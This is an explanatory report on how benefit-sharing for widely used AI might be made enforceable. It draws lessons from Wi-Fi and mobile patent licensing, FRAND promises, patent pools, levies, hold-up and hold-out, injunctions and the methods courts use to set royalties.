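# Enforceable benefit-sharing for widely used AI: lessons from patent licensing, patent pools and levies

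## Benefit-sharing and the parts of a payment scheme

Benefit-sharing is any arrangement that passes part of the gains from a technology to people who do not own it. A drug maker that sells a vaccine at cost in poor countries shares benefits, and so does a state that pays residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on its oil income. Politicians, UN bodies and some AI companies now want benefit-sharing for artificial intelligence, because a handful of companies in a few countries own the most capable systems. Their proposals tend to give more detail on why the gains should be shared than on who would collect the payments or what would happen to a company that did not pay.

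Other technologies offer some experience with collecting such payments. Owners of patents on radio and video technology have collected license fees from manufacturers around the world for decades, and governments have imposed levies on copying equipment regardless of what people copy with it.

### Why people propose it for AI

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI, sorts the motives for sharing AI's benefits into three groups. One group is economic. AI may raise incomes mostly in rich countries, and within countries it may move income from workers to the owners of capital. Poorer countries that compete on cheap labour could lose that advantage if software does the same work for less.

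Another motive is technological self-determination, a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology to suit its own needs and without undue outside control. The South Centre (2026), an intergovernmental body of developing countries, argued for this at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. It asked governments to treat AI training data as a sovereign resource, so that developing countries control how others mine their data and benefit fairly from its use.

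The remaining motive is geopolitical. A leading AI state might offer access to its technology to countries that follow safety standards, or simply to win allies and customers. This motive is in tension with self-determination because, as Dennis and colleagues point out, an offer that obliges a country to use the provider's cloud services could leave it more dependent.

Dennis and colleagues distinguish between sharing the resources for building AI (computing power, data and skilled people), sharing access to finished systems, and sharing financial proceeds. Access that seems affordable in a rich country can be expensive in a poor one. In January 2025 OpenAI charged $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus everywhere, and a year's subscription cost at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries. An advantage of sharing proceeds is that recipients can spend the money on AI or on something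 they need more. Patent licences and levies also collect money, so sharing proceeds is their closest counterpart.

Some benefit-sharing may happen without any scheme. Developers commonly bill for AI use by the token, a unit of text or other data, and prices per token were falling quickly when Dennis and colleagues wrote. People in more than 150 countries had also downloaded Meta's Llama 2, an open-weight model, which users can run on their own machines. But cheap access does not give people a share of the profits, and it does little for workers who have lost their jobs.

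Voluntary transfers between countries have a poor record. The UN has long asked rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid, and Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 OECD members exceeded that figure in 2023. In February 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion global fund to help developing countries use AI. According to UN News (2026), he described the sum as less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. That may well be a small amount, but his call does not oblige anyone to pay it.

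*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) makes a moral case that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology. It draws on human rights, the good that sharing would do, the unfairness of being born in a poor place, humanity's common stock of knowledge, and the injustice of existing economic institutions. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say they offer no detailed roadmap for sharing these benefits.

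### The Wi-Fi chip in a laptop

A laptop connects to a home network through a radio chip. The chip works with another company's router because both follow the same technical standard, a published specification of how devices must signal to one another. The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, publishes the Wi-Fi standards. Companies send engineers to its meetings with rival technical proposals, and the accepted proposals become part of the specification.

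Patents cover many of those proposals. A patent gives its owner the exclusive right to make, sell or use an invention in the country that grants it. The UK Intellectual Property Office's *Standard Essential Patent licensing* explains that a licence is the owner's consent to acts that would otherwise infringe that right. A royalty is the payment for that consent. Ordinarily, a manufacturer that dislikes the price can design around the invention, but if a standard requires the invention, a laptop made without it will fail to connect. A standard-essential patent, or SEP, is one that anyone who makes a product to the standard must infringe. A company that makes or sells such products is an implementer.

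This gives the patent owner a good deal of power. Many standards bodies therefore ask owners to promise licences on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms, usually shortened to FRAND (or RAND in the United States). The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, describes the aim in *Standard Essential Patents* as a balance between letting owners recoup their research spending and giving implementers access to the technology.

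Suppose a government instead charged a levy of 50 cents on every laptop sold and gave the money to radio researchers. The seller would owe it even if the buyer only ever connected to the internet by cable, and nobody would have to show that the laptop used a particular invention.

A Wi-Fi chip uses the work of many inventors, and thousands of manufacturers put it in products for billions of users. Patently's *The world's leading Wi-Fi patent owners* (2026) counts about 2,900 patent families essential to Wi-Fi 6, a recent version of the standard. A family is the set of patents that different countries have granted on one invention. Ten owners hold roughly 64% of these families, and dozens of others hold the rest. The Wi-Fi Alliance's *The state of connectivity* (2024) put the number of Wi-Fi devices in use that year at 21.1 billion. Puri's *Connectivity's next decade depends on 6 GHz Wi-Fi*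 (2026) reports that 583.2 million of the newer Wi-Fi 7 products shipped in 2025, or 15% of the total, which implies about 3.9 billion Wi-Fi devices shipped that year.

### Six things to settle

An enforceable payment scheme has to specify who has a claim, who pays, what the payment is calculated on, what the rate is, who receives the money, and what happens to those who refuse to pay. Leaving any of these unsettled can prevent payment, and all six are hard to settle for Wi-Fi.

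The first part of a payment scheme is the claim, which is hard to verify for Wi-Fi patents. The IEEE does not require patent owners to declare their patents, and LexisNexis' *Who Is Leading the Wi-Fi 7 Patent Race in 2026?* (2026) finds that about 92% of declarations are blanket statements that identify no specific patent. A patent can also be related to Wi-Fi without being essential to it. The analytics firm GreyB examined 314 patent families related to Wi-Fi 7 and judged only 149 of them essential, as ip fray's *New study* reports. These are estimates by companies that sell patent analysis, and another firm's experts might judge differently. Only a court can settle whether a given patent is essential, and no court will examine thousands of them.

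Making, selling and using an invention can each infringe a patent, so the owner of a Wi-Fi patent could in principle pursue the chip maker, the laptop brand, the shop or the user. Billing individual users would cost more than it raised. Owners therefore choose a collection point, the party in the supply chain that actually pays them. For Wi-Fi this is commonly the company that makes the finished device. In some industries the component supplier already holds a licence that covers its customers, in which case the device maker does not need its own. Someone has to check whether such a licence exists, or an owner may charge twice for one chip or not at all.

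The royalty base is what the parties count or value to work out the royalty. For a $5 chip inside a $1,000 laptop, a 1% royalty is five cents if the base is the chip and ten dollars if it is the laptop, though the invention is the same. The laptop's price also covers the screen, the battery and a great deal of other people's technology. Biddle's *How Many Standards in a Laptop?* identified 251 interoperability standards in one machine. Of the 197 whose patent policies it assessed, 75% were on RAND terms and 22% were royalty-free. If each of the 251 carried a charge of 1% of the laptop's price, the charges would total about two and a half times that price. This is why royalties need apportionment, which means separating the value of one contribution from the value of everything else in the product.

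The next part of a payment scheme is the rate. "Fair" and "reasonable" have no agreed legal definition, according to the UK Intellectual Property Office's guidance. The standards bodies that ask patent holders to promise licences on such terms neither enforce the promise nor decide what it requires, according to WIPO's *Strategy on Standard Essential Patents 2024–2026* (2024). Courts can set a rate, but different courts may set different rates. In a dispute between the phone makers Samsung and ZTE, the High Court in London and a court in Chongqing each determined a royalty for a worldwide licence between them, and WIPO's *Mutually beneficial terms* notes that the valuations differed.

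One published price comes from a patent pool, an arrangement by which several owners license their patents together under one contract. In January 2026 the licensing company Sisvel launched a pool for Wi-Fi 6 and Wi-Fi 7 with ten owners, who between them hold about a fifth of the relevant patents. It asks $0.50 for a Wi-Fi 6 device and $0.60 for a Wi-Fi 7 device, if the maker complies with its terms. LexisNexis scales these figures up to the whole field:

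$$\frac{\$0.50}{0.20} = \$2.50 \qquad\qquad \frac{\$0.60}{0.20} = \$3.00$$

A charge of $3.00 on each Wi-Fi 7 product shipped in 2025 would total about $1.75 billion. This rough estimate assumes that every patent is worth the same and that owners outside the pool would ask for, and get, the pool's price. But it gives an idea of how a charge too small for a laptop buyer to notice adds up.

In patent licensing, deciding who receives the money is nearly the same as the first problem, because the royalty goes to whoever owns the right. The owner need not be the inventor. Patently ranks Acacia Research fifth among owners of Wi-Fi 6 patents, but Acacia bought those patents from other companies and took no part in the research or in writing the standard. For AI the two problems are completely separate. If the claimant is "humanity", somebody must still choose between equal shares for each country,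 equal shares for each person and larger shares for the poorest. Dennis and colleagues leave these choices open, along with whether to pay people directly or go through governments that might keep the money.

The last part of a payment scheme is a way to deal with refusal to pay. A patent owner whose letters go unanswered can sue, as Australia's national science agency did over Wi-Fi, and a court may award damages or forbid sales. The owner can also demand more than the invention is worth because the implementer can no longer switch away from it, which lawyers call hold-up. Implementers can in turn use the invention unlicensed and delay payment because lawsuits are slow and uncertain, which is called hold-out. Sisvel, which has an interest in selling licences to its own patent pool, warns that licensing every essential Wi-Fi patent can take dozens of separate deals. A maker facing that many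 deals might reasonably wait to see who sues. Patently counts about 40 companies with a licence from Sisvel's Wi-Fi 6 pool. That is a small share of the firms that make Wi-Fi products, but the rest are not all holding out, because some will have licences directly from the owners.

### Where the obligation comes from

The six parts depend on an obligation to pay, which can come from a property right, a voluntary promise or a statute.

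A patent is a property right, so its owner can demand payment from a company that has never agreed to anything. This is the patent system's great strength as a way to collect payment. However, the owner must have a valid patent in the right country and prove that the company's product uses the patented invention.

A promise binds only the party that makes it. FRAND is a promise by the patent owner, who wants to collect payment, and it limits what the owner may ask. The implementer's duty to pay comes from the patent itself. Proposals for AI rely instead on a promise by the party that would pay. Under a windfall clause, a developer promises in advance to give away a rising share of its profits if they become extremely large. Without that promise, no patent would oblige the developer to pay.

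*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a paper in economic theory, gives a reason to doubt that companies would make such promises unprompted. In its model, firms that automate can share profits with workers, who spend part of what they receive on the industry's products. Each firm bears the full cost of its own sharing, while the extra demand is spread across all of them. If there are ten firms and workers spend half of the money within the industry, a firm that gives away a dollar gets five cents back as demand. Every firm therefore does best to share nothing, whatever the others do. The model's firms care only about the profit they keep. A real company might also value its reputation or a quieter relationship with governments, but those motives would have to outweigh the 95 cents it loses on each dollar shared.

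A legislature can impose a tax or levy on everyone within its reach, without relying on patents or volunteers, and use the state's existing powers to collect it. Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) favour this approach in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*. So does Senator Bernie Sanders, whose bill would give the American public a 50% stake in the country's largest AI companies, as reported in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026). But a statute depends on votes and is harder to enforce abroad. A country where people use AI heavily but no one develops it can tax what happens on its own territory, but may have trouble taxing a foreign developer's profits.

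### Paying inventors and paying the public

Patent licensing exists to reward inventors and whoever buys their rights. A Wi-Fi patent pool that collected from every laptop maker in the world and divided the proceeds among ten companies would have done its job, even if the people who use Wi-Fi received nothing. The AI proposals are mostly meant to benefit people who own no patents and invented nothing, many of whom are included for that reason. A royalty system that collects well is therefore evidence that someone can charge for diffuse use, but not that the money would reach the public. The higher prices that fund the royalties may also fall on the same people benefit-sharing is meant to help.

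Patent law requires contributions to be traced, at great expense, and a contributor who cannot show title receives nothing. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, by contrast, consider it impossible to work out in detail who contributed what to the knowledge behind modern AI, and conclude that the best practical course is to let everyone benefit. Their example of a technology that did spread its benefits is the three-point seat belt, which a Volvo engineer invented in 1959. Volvo patented the design but let other car makers use it without paying a royalty.

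## How a promise to license becomes binding

In March 2009 the Chinese equipment maker Huawei notified a European standards body of its patent on a synchronisation signal for mobile networks, and promised to license it on FRAND terms. Two years later Huawei sued its rival ZTE, which was selling equipment in Germany that used the invention and paying nothing for it. Huawei had signed no licence with ZTE, but its promise to the standards body still restricted what it could ask a court to do.

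### Declaring a patent

The standards body was the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), a French association that develops mobile phone standards with six counterparts in Asia and the United States. ETSI (2022) sets out the procedure in its Intellectual Property Rights Policy. A member that submits a technical proposal must tell ETSI, in good faith, about any of its own patents that might be essential if the proposal is adopted, but it does not have to search its files for them.

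ETSI's Director-General then asks the owner to promise in writing, within three months, that it is "prepared to grant irrevocable licences" on FRAND terms. The licences must cover making, selling, repairing and using equipment that follows the standard. The owner cannot withdraw the promise. The promise also covers patents on the same invention in other countries, unless the owner excludes some of them in writing when making it. The owner may require anyone who asks for a licence to license its own essential patents in return.

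ETSI has the most leverage before it publishes a standard. If an owner refuses to promise to license the patent, the members look for another technology that does the same job, and if they find none, work on the standard stops. After publication, the members can vote to rewrite the standard so that it no longer needs the patent, or ask the European Commission to step in. But by then companies have built products around the standard, and a rewrite could waste their investment.

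ETSI does not check whether a patent is valid or essential, and ETSI's *Intellectual Property Rights (IPRs)* leaves licence terms to the companies. There may be little to check at this stage, because the engineers have not finished the standard. Owners also have a reason to declare many patents, because a longer list can support a claim for more royalties. Tens of thousands of patents and applications have been declared for a mobile standard, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Statement of Facts and Issues* in a dispute between Apple and the patent-licensing company Optis, and nobody can reliably say how many of those declarations are wrong.

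### How a stranger can rely on the promise

A contract ordinarily gives rights only to the parties who made it. Under that rule, a phone maker that took no part in the exchange between ETSI and the patent owner could not enforce the owner's promise to license. French law, which governs ETSI's policy, has an exception called *stipulation pour autrui*, a contract for the benefit of a third party. In life insurance, for example, the insurer makes its promise to the customer, and the customer's widow can claim the money although she signed nothing. Similarly, the patent owner makes its promise to ETSI, and any company that builds to the standard can enforce it.

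The UK Supreme Court adopted this reading in *Unwired Planet International Ltd and another v Huawei Technologies (UK) Co Ltd* (2020), though it discussed French law in only a few sentences. A judge in Paris had provisionally taken the same view a few months earlier, under Article 1205 of the French Civil Code. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *FRAND undertakings* (2020), nobody had put the question to a French court before, and lawyers in Britain and Germany had reached different answers.

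European competition law can also enforce the promise, without relying on contract, because it forbids a dominant company from abusing its position. In *Huawei v ZTE* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a FRAND promise creates a legitimate expectation that the patent owner will grant licences. Refusing a licence can therefore be an abuse, and a company facing a ban on its products can raise that abuse as a defence.

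The promise lets an implementer demand a licence on terms that a court accepts as FRAND. It is not itself a licence, so an implementer that starts selling phones without signing one is infringing the patent, even if it intends to pay.

The promise also has to survive a sale of the patent, or an owner could escape it by selling to a friendly company. ETSI treats the promise as binding on every later owner. Because it may not be binding under some countries' laws, ETSI also tells sellers to write the obligation into the contract of sale. Optis assembled its portfolio from patents that Ericsson, LG, Panasonic and Samsung once owned, and the FRAND promise applies to all of those patents.

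### The IEEE's letter of assurance

The IEEE, which publishes the Wi-Fi standards, obtains promises from patent owners in a document called a letter of assurance. Under the *Standards Board Bylaws* of its standards arm, IEEE SA, it requests a letter when it learns that a standard may require someone's patent. The owner can promise never to enforce the patent against products that follow the standard, or to license it to everyone who asks, either free or at a reasonable rate. The owner can also decline. The bylaws require the IEEE to make its request "without coercion", and a refusal goes to a patent committee.

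Once the IEEE has accepted a letter, the owner cannot revoke it, and the letter lasts until the IEEE retires the standard. The IEEE's bylaws go further than ETSI's policy in defining the price. Under them, a reasonable rate compensates the owner for the use of the invention but excludes any value that comes from its inclusion in the standard.

IEEE SA's *IEEE-SA Patent Policy* (2017) describes an accepted letter as a contract between the IEEE and the patent holder, with implementers as its "intended beneficiaries". This arrangement works roughly like the French device ETSI uses, and American courts have enforced it. Motorola had made such promises to the IEEE about its Wi-Fi patents and to another standards body about its video patents. Microsoft thought Motorola's prices were unreasonable and sued for breach of contract. A federal judge held a trial to determine a reasonable rate for the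 worldwide portfolio, and in the meantime barred Motorola from enforcing any sales ban it might win in Germany. A user who cannot get an acceptable offer can therefore take the patent owner to court without waiting to be sued.

### Why owners agree to limit their price

The UK Supreme Court observed that including a technology in a standard assures it of customers, while the alternatives may well disappear. A patent owner can therefore earn more from a standard even at a much lower royalty. For example, a royalty of $2 on each of a million specialised devices would bring in $2 million, while 5 cents on each of a billion standard phones would bring in $50 million.

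Many patent owners also make phones and need licences from one another. Such a company gives up some pricing power over its own patents in return for protection from everyone else's. An implementer with no patents gains even more, because it can design a product knowing that no owner who has made the promise may refuse outright to license it.

The bargain depends on the promise not burdening the owner too much. Sisvel's *The truth about the creation of the ETSI IPR policy* recounts that ETSI adopted a stricter policy in 1993 but never put it into practice. Motorola, Philips, AT&T and Apple had opposed it. In the 1994 replacement, ETSI asked owners to be prepared to grant FRAND licences and did not define FRAND any further. Sisvel makes its money from patent licensing and dislikes the 1993 policy. Still, the episode may help explain why such an important term is so vague, since fewer owners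 would have signed a more exact promise.

The IEEE had a similar experience when it tightened its policy in 2015, partly by barring patent owners from seeking sales bans in most circumstances. Kidon IP's *IEEE and ANSI Reach Agreement to Conceal Negative Letters of Assurance*, also by a critic of the policy, cites a 2020 US Justice Department letter that noted a significant increase in letters from owners refusing to make the promise. The IEEE's revised policy took effect in January 2023. A column from Competition Policy International (2023) called the changes relatively minor in substance but criticized them for making the rules on sales bans and reasonable rates less certain.

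A standards body can ask for a promise because it offers something in return. An AI developer that promises to share its profits gets no comparable reward from the recipients, so someone else would have to provide one.

### Hold-up, hold-out and the arithmetic of waiting

Hold-up becomes possible once users are locked in to an invention. For example, engineers writing a standard might choose between a patented method and a rival that would cost phone makers 20 cents more per device. Before they decide, the patent owner cannot charge more than 20 cents per device. Once the standard requires the patented method, the owner could ask for several dollars.

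An implementer that holds out keeps using the invention without paying. It may deny that it needs a licence, dispute each patent in turn, or keep negotiating for years. It may never pay, or the owner may tire and accept less than a fair rate.

A simple calculation shows the attraction. A phone maker owes $10 million in fair royalties. If it waits, there is a 40% chance that a court eventually makes it pay, with 20% interest, which comes to $12 million. Its lawyers will cost $3 million whether it wins or loses. The expected cost of waiting is

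$$0.4 \times (\$10\text{m} \times 1.2) + \$3\text{m} = \$7.8\text{m}$$

On average, then, the phone maker saves $2.2 million by not paying. Waiting costs less as long as the chance of having to pay is below about 58%. The interest makes little difference because it compensates the owner for the delay, while the saving comes from the 60% chance of never paying. With the other numbers unchanged, the interest would have to reach 75% before waiting stopped saving money.

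The owner's position is worse. It can expect $4.8 million from the lawsuit, and if its own lawyers also cost $3 million, it keeps $1.8 million of a $10 million debt. An offer of $5 million today would look attractive. Hold-out can therefore lower the price even when the parties settle and no judge ever hears of it. (The example ignores any order that the loser pay the winner's legal costs, which would change the figures somewhat.)

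The numbers are invented, but real patent lawsuits are at least as unpredictable. Optis sued Apple in Texas in 2019 over patents on 4G technology. According to the UK Supreme Court's statement of facts, a jury awarded Optis $506.2 million in 2020, but the judge set it aside because the jury had not assessed it on a FRAND basis. A second jury awarded $300 million in 2021. An appeals court threw out both that award and the finding of infringement in 2025. In February 2026, a third jury found that Apple had not infringed the patents.

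Delay also uses up the life of a patent. In the parallel English case, a judge ruled on 16 October 2020 that Apple had infringed one of Optis's patents. The patent expired four days after the ruling. An appeal court later decided that Apple had not infringed it.

### The threat of an injunction

Damages compensate an owner for use of its invention. An injunction is a court order to stop that use, which for a phone maker means taking products off the market. It is the strongest sanction against hold-out, but it also lets an owner hold up an implementer. Much of the law on standard-essential patents concerns when an owner that has made a FRAND promise may still seek an injunction.

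The CJEU answered that question in *Huawei v ZTE*. German courts had previously expected the user to make an unconditional offer and behave as if it already had a licence, paying royalties as it went. The European Commission, in a case against Samsung, had seemed to suggest that a user's willingness to negotiate was enough to rule out an injunction. The CJEU instead gave each side a series of things to do:

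1. The owner tells the user which patent it is infringing and how.
2. The user states that it is willing to take a licence on FRAND terms.
3. The owner makes a specific written offer, giving the royalty and the method of calculating it.
4. The user responds diligently and in good faith, without delaying tactics. If it rejects the offer, it promptly makes a specific counter-offer in writing, also on FRAND terms.
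5. If the owner rejects the counter-offer, a user that is already selling products provides security for the royalties, such as a bank guarantee or a deposit. The amount has to take account of past use.
6. If the two still disagree, they may jointly ask an independent third party to set the royalty.

An owner that follows this procedure can seek an injunction against an unresponsive user without abusing its position. A user that rejects the owner's offer without making a proper counter-offer loses the right to complain of abuse. A user can still dispute whether the patents are valid or essential while it negotiates. The procedure applies only to injunctions and product recalls, so an owner can sue for damages without following it.

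These steps make the parties negotiate, but they do not set a price. In *Unwired Planet v Huawei*, an English court set one. Unwired Planet, a licensing company, had bought patents from Ericsson, and Huawei's licence from Ericsson had expired in 2012, so this time Huawei was the user. English judges found two of Unwired's UK patents valid and essential and two others invalid. Huawei offered to take a licence for the United Kingdom alone, but the trial judge decided that a worldwide licence was FRAND, set its terms, and ordered Huawei to take it or stop infringing in the UK.

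Huawei objected that an English court had no right to make it pay for foreign patents that might be invalid. The UK Supreme Court agreed that only a country's own courts can decide whether its patents are valid, but it was interpreting a promise to license that applied internationally. Neither side could realistically test hundreds or thousands of patents one by one, so companies in the industry license whole portfolios at a price that should account for some patents being invalid. A user with serious doubts about important foreign patents could ask for a clause lowering the royalty if it later challenged them successfully.

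Huawei also argued that Unwired only wanted money, so damages should be enough. Huawei's own witness had accepted that the cost of suing over every patent in every country would be "impossibly high". The UK Supreme Court concluded that with damages alone, a user would have an incentive to keep infringing until a court in each country forced it to pay. Unwired also could not use the injunction to extort an excessive fee, because it could get the injunction only by offering terms that the court considered FRAND.

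In its English dispute with Optis, Apple wanted to see the court's price before deciding whether to take the licence or leave the UK market. The High Court refused to allow this in 2021, and Managing IP's *Court of Appeal upholds landmark Apple v Optis ruling* reports that the appeal judges agreed in October 2022. Under these rulings, a company that wants the benefit of the FRAND promise must commit in advance to whatever licence the court sets, as Apple did, or face an injunction.

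### What the injunction changes

The patent owner no longer has to win in one country after another, since one valid and infringed UK patent can lead to a worldwide licence. If the phone maker's chance of having to pay rises from 40% to 80% as a result, waiting costs it $12.6 million on average, so it does better to pay the $10 million now. Even at 40%, paying now is better if defeat would also interrupt sales and cost the company more than $5.5 million in profit.

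The same arithmetic shows why the FRAND promise matters. Suppose that the owner had made no promise, could refuse a licence on any terms, and could obtain a ban that would cost the phone maker $50 million in profit. The expected cost of fighting would be

$$0.4 \times (\$12\text{m} + \$50\text{m}) + \$3\text{m} = \$27.8\text{m}$$

To avoid a ban, the phone maker would rationally pay up to $27.8 million for a licence worth $10 million. The promise lets it avoid the ban by accepting the court's price instead.

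An injunction puts little pressure on a company that earns little in the market it covers. A company that earns $2 million in the UK might leave rather than pay $10 million in worldwide royalties. Huawei pointed out to the UK Supreme Court that a company that withdrew would owe damages only for the UK patents it had infringed. A small country would face the same limit if it tried to use access to its market to make a foreign AI company pay.

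American courts grant injunctions less readily. For years the appeals court for patent cases had treated them as nearly automatic once an owner proved infringement. The US Supreme Court rejected this in *eBay v MercExchange* (2006). An owner must now show that it has suffered irreparable harm, that money cannot adequately compensate it, that the balance of hardships favours an injunction, and that the public interest would not suffer. Justice Kennedy, writing for four of the judges, worried about companies that use the threat of an injunction to charge exorbitant fees for a small component of a product. But the court declined to rule that an owner willing to license its patents can never get an injunction.

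An owner that has made a FRAND promise has trouble meeting the test for an injunction, since it has already agreed to accept money. In *Apple v Motorola* (2014) the appeals court denied an injunction on a standard-essential patent largely for that reason, but left open an injunction against a user that refuses a FRAND licence or unreasonably delays negotiations. For Wi-Fi patents, the IEEE's bylaws add a contractual limit by barring an owner that has promised licences from seeking an injunction against an implementer willing to negotiate in good faith. Going to court over the price does not by itself make an implementer unwilling. A company prepared to litigate in the United States may therefore face something closer to the original $7.8 million calculation.

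### How common is each?

Hold-up and hold-out are hard to count, partly because many licence agreements are confidential. Judging a demand too high or an offer too low also requires knowing the fair price, which is usually what the parties are disputing.

Companies' positions tend to follow their interests. Huawei pressed for an injunction when it owned the patent and called one disproportionate when it was the user. Official opinion has also shifted. Haas and Singh (2023) describe how the US Justice Department replaced its 2015 letter on the IEEE's policy in September 2020, saying that others had wrongly cited the letter as an endorsement and that the policy's terms favoured implementers. By April 2021, under a new administration, the department was treating the replacement as mere "advocacy" and had seemingly reinstated the original. Patent owners and phone makers had probably not changed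 their behaviour much in those seven months.

The dispute between Optis and Apple is unusual because the offers are public. In 2017 Optis asked for $0.86 per device, and later for the equivalent of $1.15. In 2018 Apple offered a lump sum of $35 million. In May 2025 the English Court of Appeal set the royalty at $0.15 per device, for a total of $502 million, and *Optis v Apple* (Warne, 2025) puts the interest at about another $200 million. Measured against the court's award, Optis had asked for roughly six to eight times the fair price, and Apple had offered about a fourteenth of it. The comparison is rough because the two sides structured their offers differently, but Optis seems to have attempted hold-up and Apple hold-out.

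The High Court had earlier set a royalty about a tenth as large, which makes Apple's offer look far more reasonable and Optis's demands far less so. Apple, which had been selling 4G iPhones since September 2012, appealed to the UK Supreme Court, where a three-day hearing ended on 1 July 2026 (Clarke-Williams, *Apple and Optis clash over future of FRAND rates*, 2026). The law firm Linklaters thought the judges had shown some sympathy for several of Apple's arguments, with the outcome still open (*FRAND at the UK Supreme Court*, 2026).

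## How courts price one contribution to a shared technology

On 2 December 2026, the UK Supreme Court decided Apple's appeal and unanimously set aside both English royalties, the $56.43 million that the High Court set in 2023 and the $502 million with which the Court of Appeal replaced it (McDermott, 2026, *UK Supreme Court Sets Aside Award in Optis v. Apple*). The High Court must now set a new royalty, almost eight years after Optis sued in February 2019. The estimate that Optis had asked for six to eight times a fair royalty, and that Apple had offered a fourteenth of one, no longer has a basis because it relied on the Court of Appeal's figure.

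Legally, a FRAND royalty is the one that a willing patent owner and a willing implementer would agree on if neither tried hold-up or hold-out. Real companies bargain as hard as they can, so courts have to estimate this royalty, either from licences that companies have already signed or by dividing up a total royalty for the whole standard.

### Working from comparable licences

A comparable licence is an existing deal similar enough to the disputed one to be evidence of its price. Licences are hard to compare because their prices take different forms. Some charge a fixed sum per device and others a percentage of the device's price. Large companies often pay a lump sum, which gives both sides certainty.

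Lord Justice Birss (2025), in *Optis v Apple FRAND appeal*, describes how accountants "unpack" a lump sum into the royalty per device that it represents. They estimate how many devices the parties expected the payment to cover. They also have to decide what to do about past sales, because a licence often forgives earlier unlicensed use without stating how much of the money was for that. Leaving out interest and discounts, the calculation is

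$$r = \frac{L}{F + wP}$$

where *r* is the royalty per device, *L* the lump sum, *F* the number of future devices, *P* the number of past devices, and *w* the price of a past device relative to a future one.

Suppose a phone maker paid a patent owner $20 million to license 200 million future phones and settle claims over 100 million past ones. If the royalty was the same for past and future phones, it was 6.7 cents per phone. If the owner charged nothing for past phones, the royalty on future phones was 10 cents. If the owner charged half as much for past phones as for future ones, the royalty on future phones was 8 cents. An expert can defend any of these three figures from the same contract.

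If the licence came from a different patent owner, the court also has to adjust for the size of the two portfolios:

$$r_{\text{new}} = r \times \frac{s_{\text{new}}}{s_{\text{old}}}$$

Here *s* is each owner's share of the patents essential to the standard. A royalty of 8 cents to an owner with 2% of the patents suggests 2 cents for an owner with 0.5%, if their patents are equally good. Birss recommends starting with the owner's own earlier licences, which don't require this assumption because they cover the same patents.

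Cross-licences also need adjusting, because when two manufacturers license each other's patents, the contract usually records only the difference between what each owes. If company A owes $10 million for company B's patents and B owes $4 million for A's, A pays B $6 million. Treating that payment as the price of B's patents understates the price by 40%.

The choice between a percentage and a fixed sum can matter more than any of this. In an example from Birss, the maker of a $200 phone pays a royalty of $10. The maker of a $400 phone should also pay $10 if the comparison is in dollars, or $20 if it is in percentages. Apple argued for dollars because its phones are expensive for reasons that have little to do with 4G. Optis had wanted a percentage but had dropped this by the appeal.

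Calculating a royalty from existing licences does not remove the effects of bargaining power on those licences. Optis had licensed its patents mostly to small companies. Scaling up the royalties in its licences to cover every essential patent gave a total of more than 30% of a phone's price. The same calculation using Apple's licences from other patent owners gave 3% to 8%. Apple attributed the difference to hold-up by Optis, and Optis attributed it to hold-out by Apple, though both may have occurred.

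Courts that agree on the evidence can set fairly similar royalty rates. In *InterDigital v Lenovo*, another English dispute over mobile patents, the trial judge set a rate of $0.175 per device, and the Court of Appeal raised it by about 30% to $0.225.

### Dividing a total royalty

The top-down method starts with the amount that an implementer should pay for all the essential patents together. An owner then receives a part of it in proportion to its patents:

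$$R_i = T \times \frac{n_i}{N}$$

*T* is the total royalty per device, *n<sub>i</sub>* is the number of essential patents that the owner holds, and *N* is the total number of essential patents. If the total royalty is $20 per phone and an owner holds 50 of 10,000 patents, it receives 10 cents per phone.

The method's main advantage is that it controls royalty stacking, the accumulation of separate royalties on one product. Each owner's demand can seem modest on its own even if the total would make the product unprofitable. The trial judge in *Optis v Apple* thought that no manufacturer could stay in business paying the total implied by Optis's licences, although some small companies had agreed to those terms. The method prevents this by fixing the total, so a larger share for one owner leaves less for the others.

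But the top-down method needs a figure for the total royalty. Birss lists figures that courts have adopted or implied for mobile standards. A Japanese court used 5% of the price of the device, an American court used 6% to 10%, and the English trial judgment in *Unwired Planet* implied 8.8%. The original royalty in *InterDigital v Lenovo* implied only 1%. On a $400 phone, these totals run from $4 to $40. As the trial judge in *Unwired Planet*, Birss found companies' public statements about the total a difficult basis for a figure. A court can instead infer the total from existing licences, but any mistakes it makes in unpacking those licences carry over into the top-down result. Birss prefers to use the top-down method as a check on a price that comes from comparable licences.

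Counting the patents is the other difficulty, because many that owners declare essential turn out not to be. Engineers may later drop the feature a patent covers, or a patent office may narrow an application until it no longer covers the standard. In an early check of 3G declarations, Goodman and Myers (2005) judged only about a fifth of the patent families essential.

Over-declaration distorts owners' shares because some owners are more careful than others about which patents they declare essential. If everyone over-declared by the same proportion, the shares would still be correct. Suppose an owner holds 100 of 10,000 declared patents, and only 2,000 of the 10,000 are essential. Its declared share is 1%, but its true share is 3% if 60 of its patents are essential and 0.5% if only 10 are. A court that relies on declarations awards the careful owner a third of what it is due and the careless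 one double.

Checking every patent would be very expensive, so courts rely on databases and samples. The trial judge in *Optis v Apple* considered a total of 26,600 patents but then used 22,000, which raises every owner's share by about a fifth. Small portfolios are especially sensitive to errors in these counts.

### The price of 19 Wi-Fi patents

*In re Innovatio* (2013), a decision by Judge James Holderman of the federal court in Chicago, applied the top-down method to Wi-Fi. Innovatio, a patent-licensing company, had sued hotels, coffee shops and other businesses that offered Wi-Fi to their customers. Cisco, Netgear and other equipment makers joined the litigation to defend the products they had sold. Innovatio wanted royalties based on finished products, from an average of $3.39 for a wireless access point to as much as $36.90 for a bar-code scanner. The equipment makers proposed between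 0.72 and 3.09 cents per chip.

Holderman chose the chip as the royalty base because Innovatio had no credible way to separate the value of Wi-Fi from the rest of each product. He took the chip maker's profit as the most that it could pay for all the patents together. The average chip had sold for $14.85, and the profit margin was 12.1%:

$$\$14.85 \times 0.121 \approx \$1.80$$

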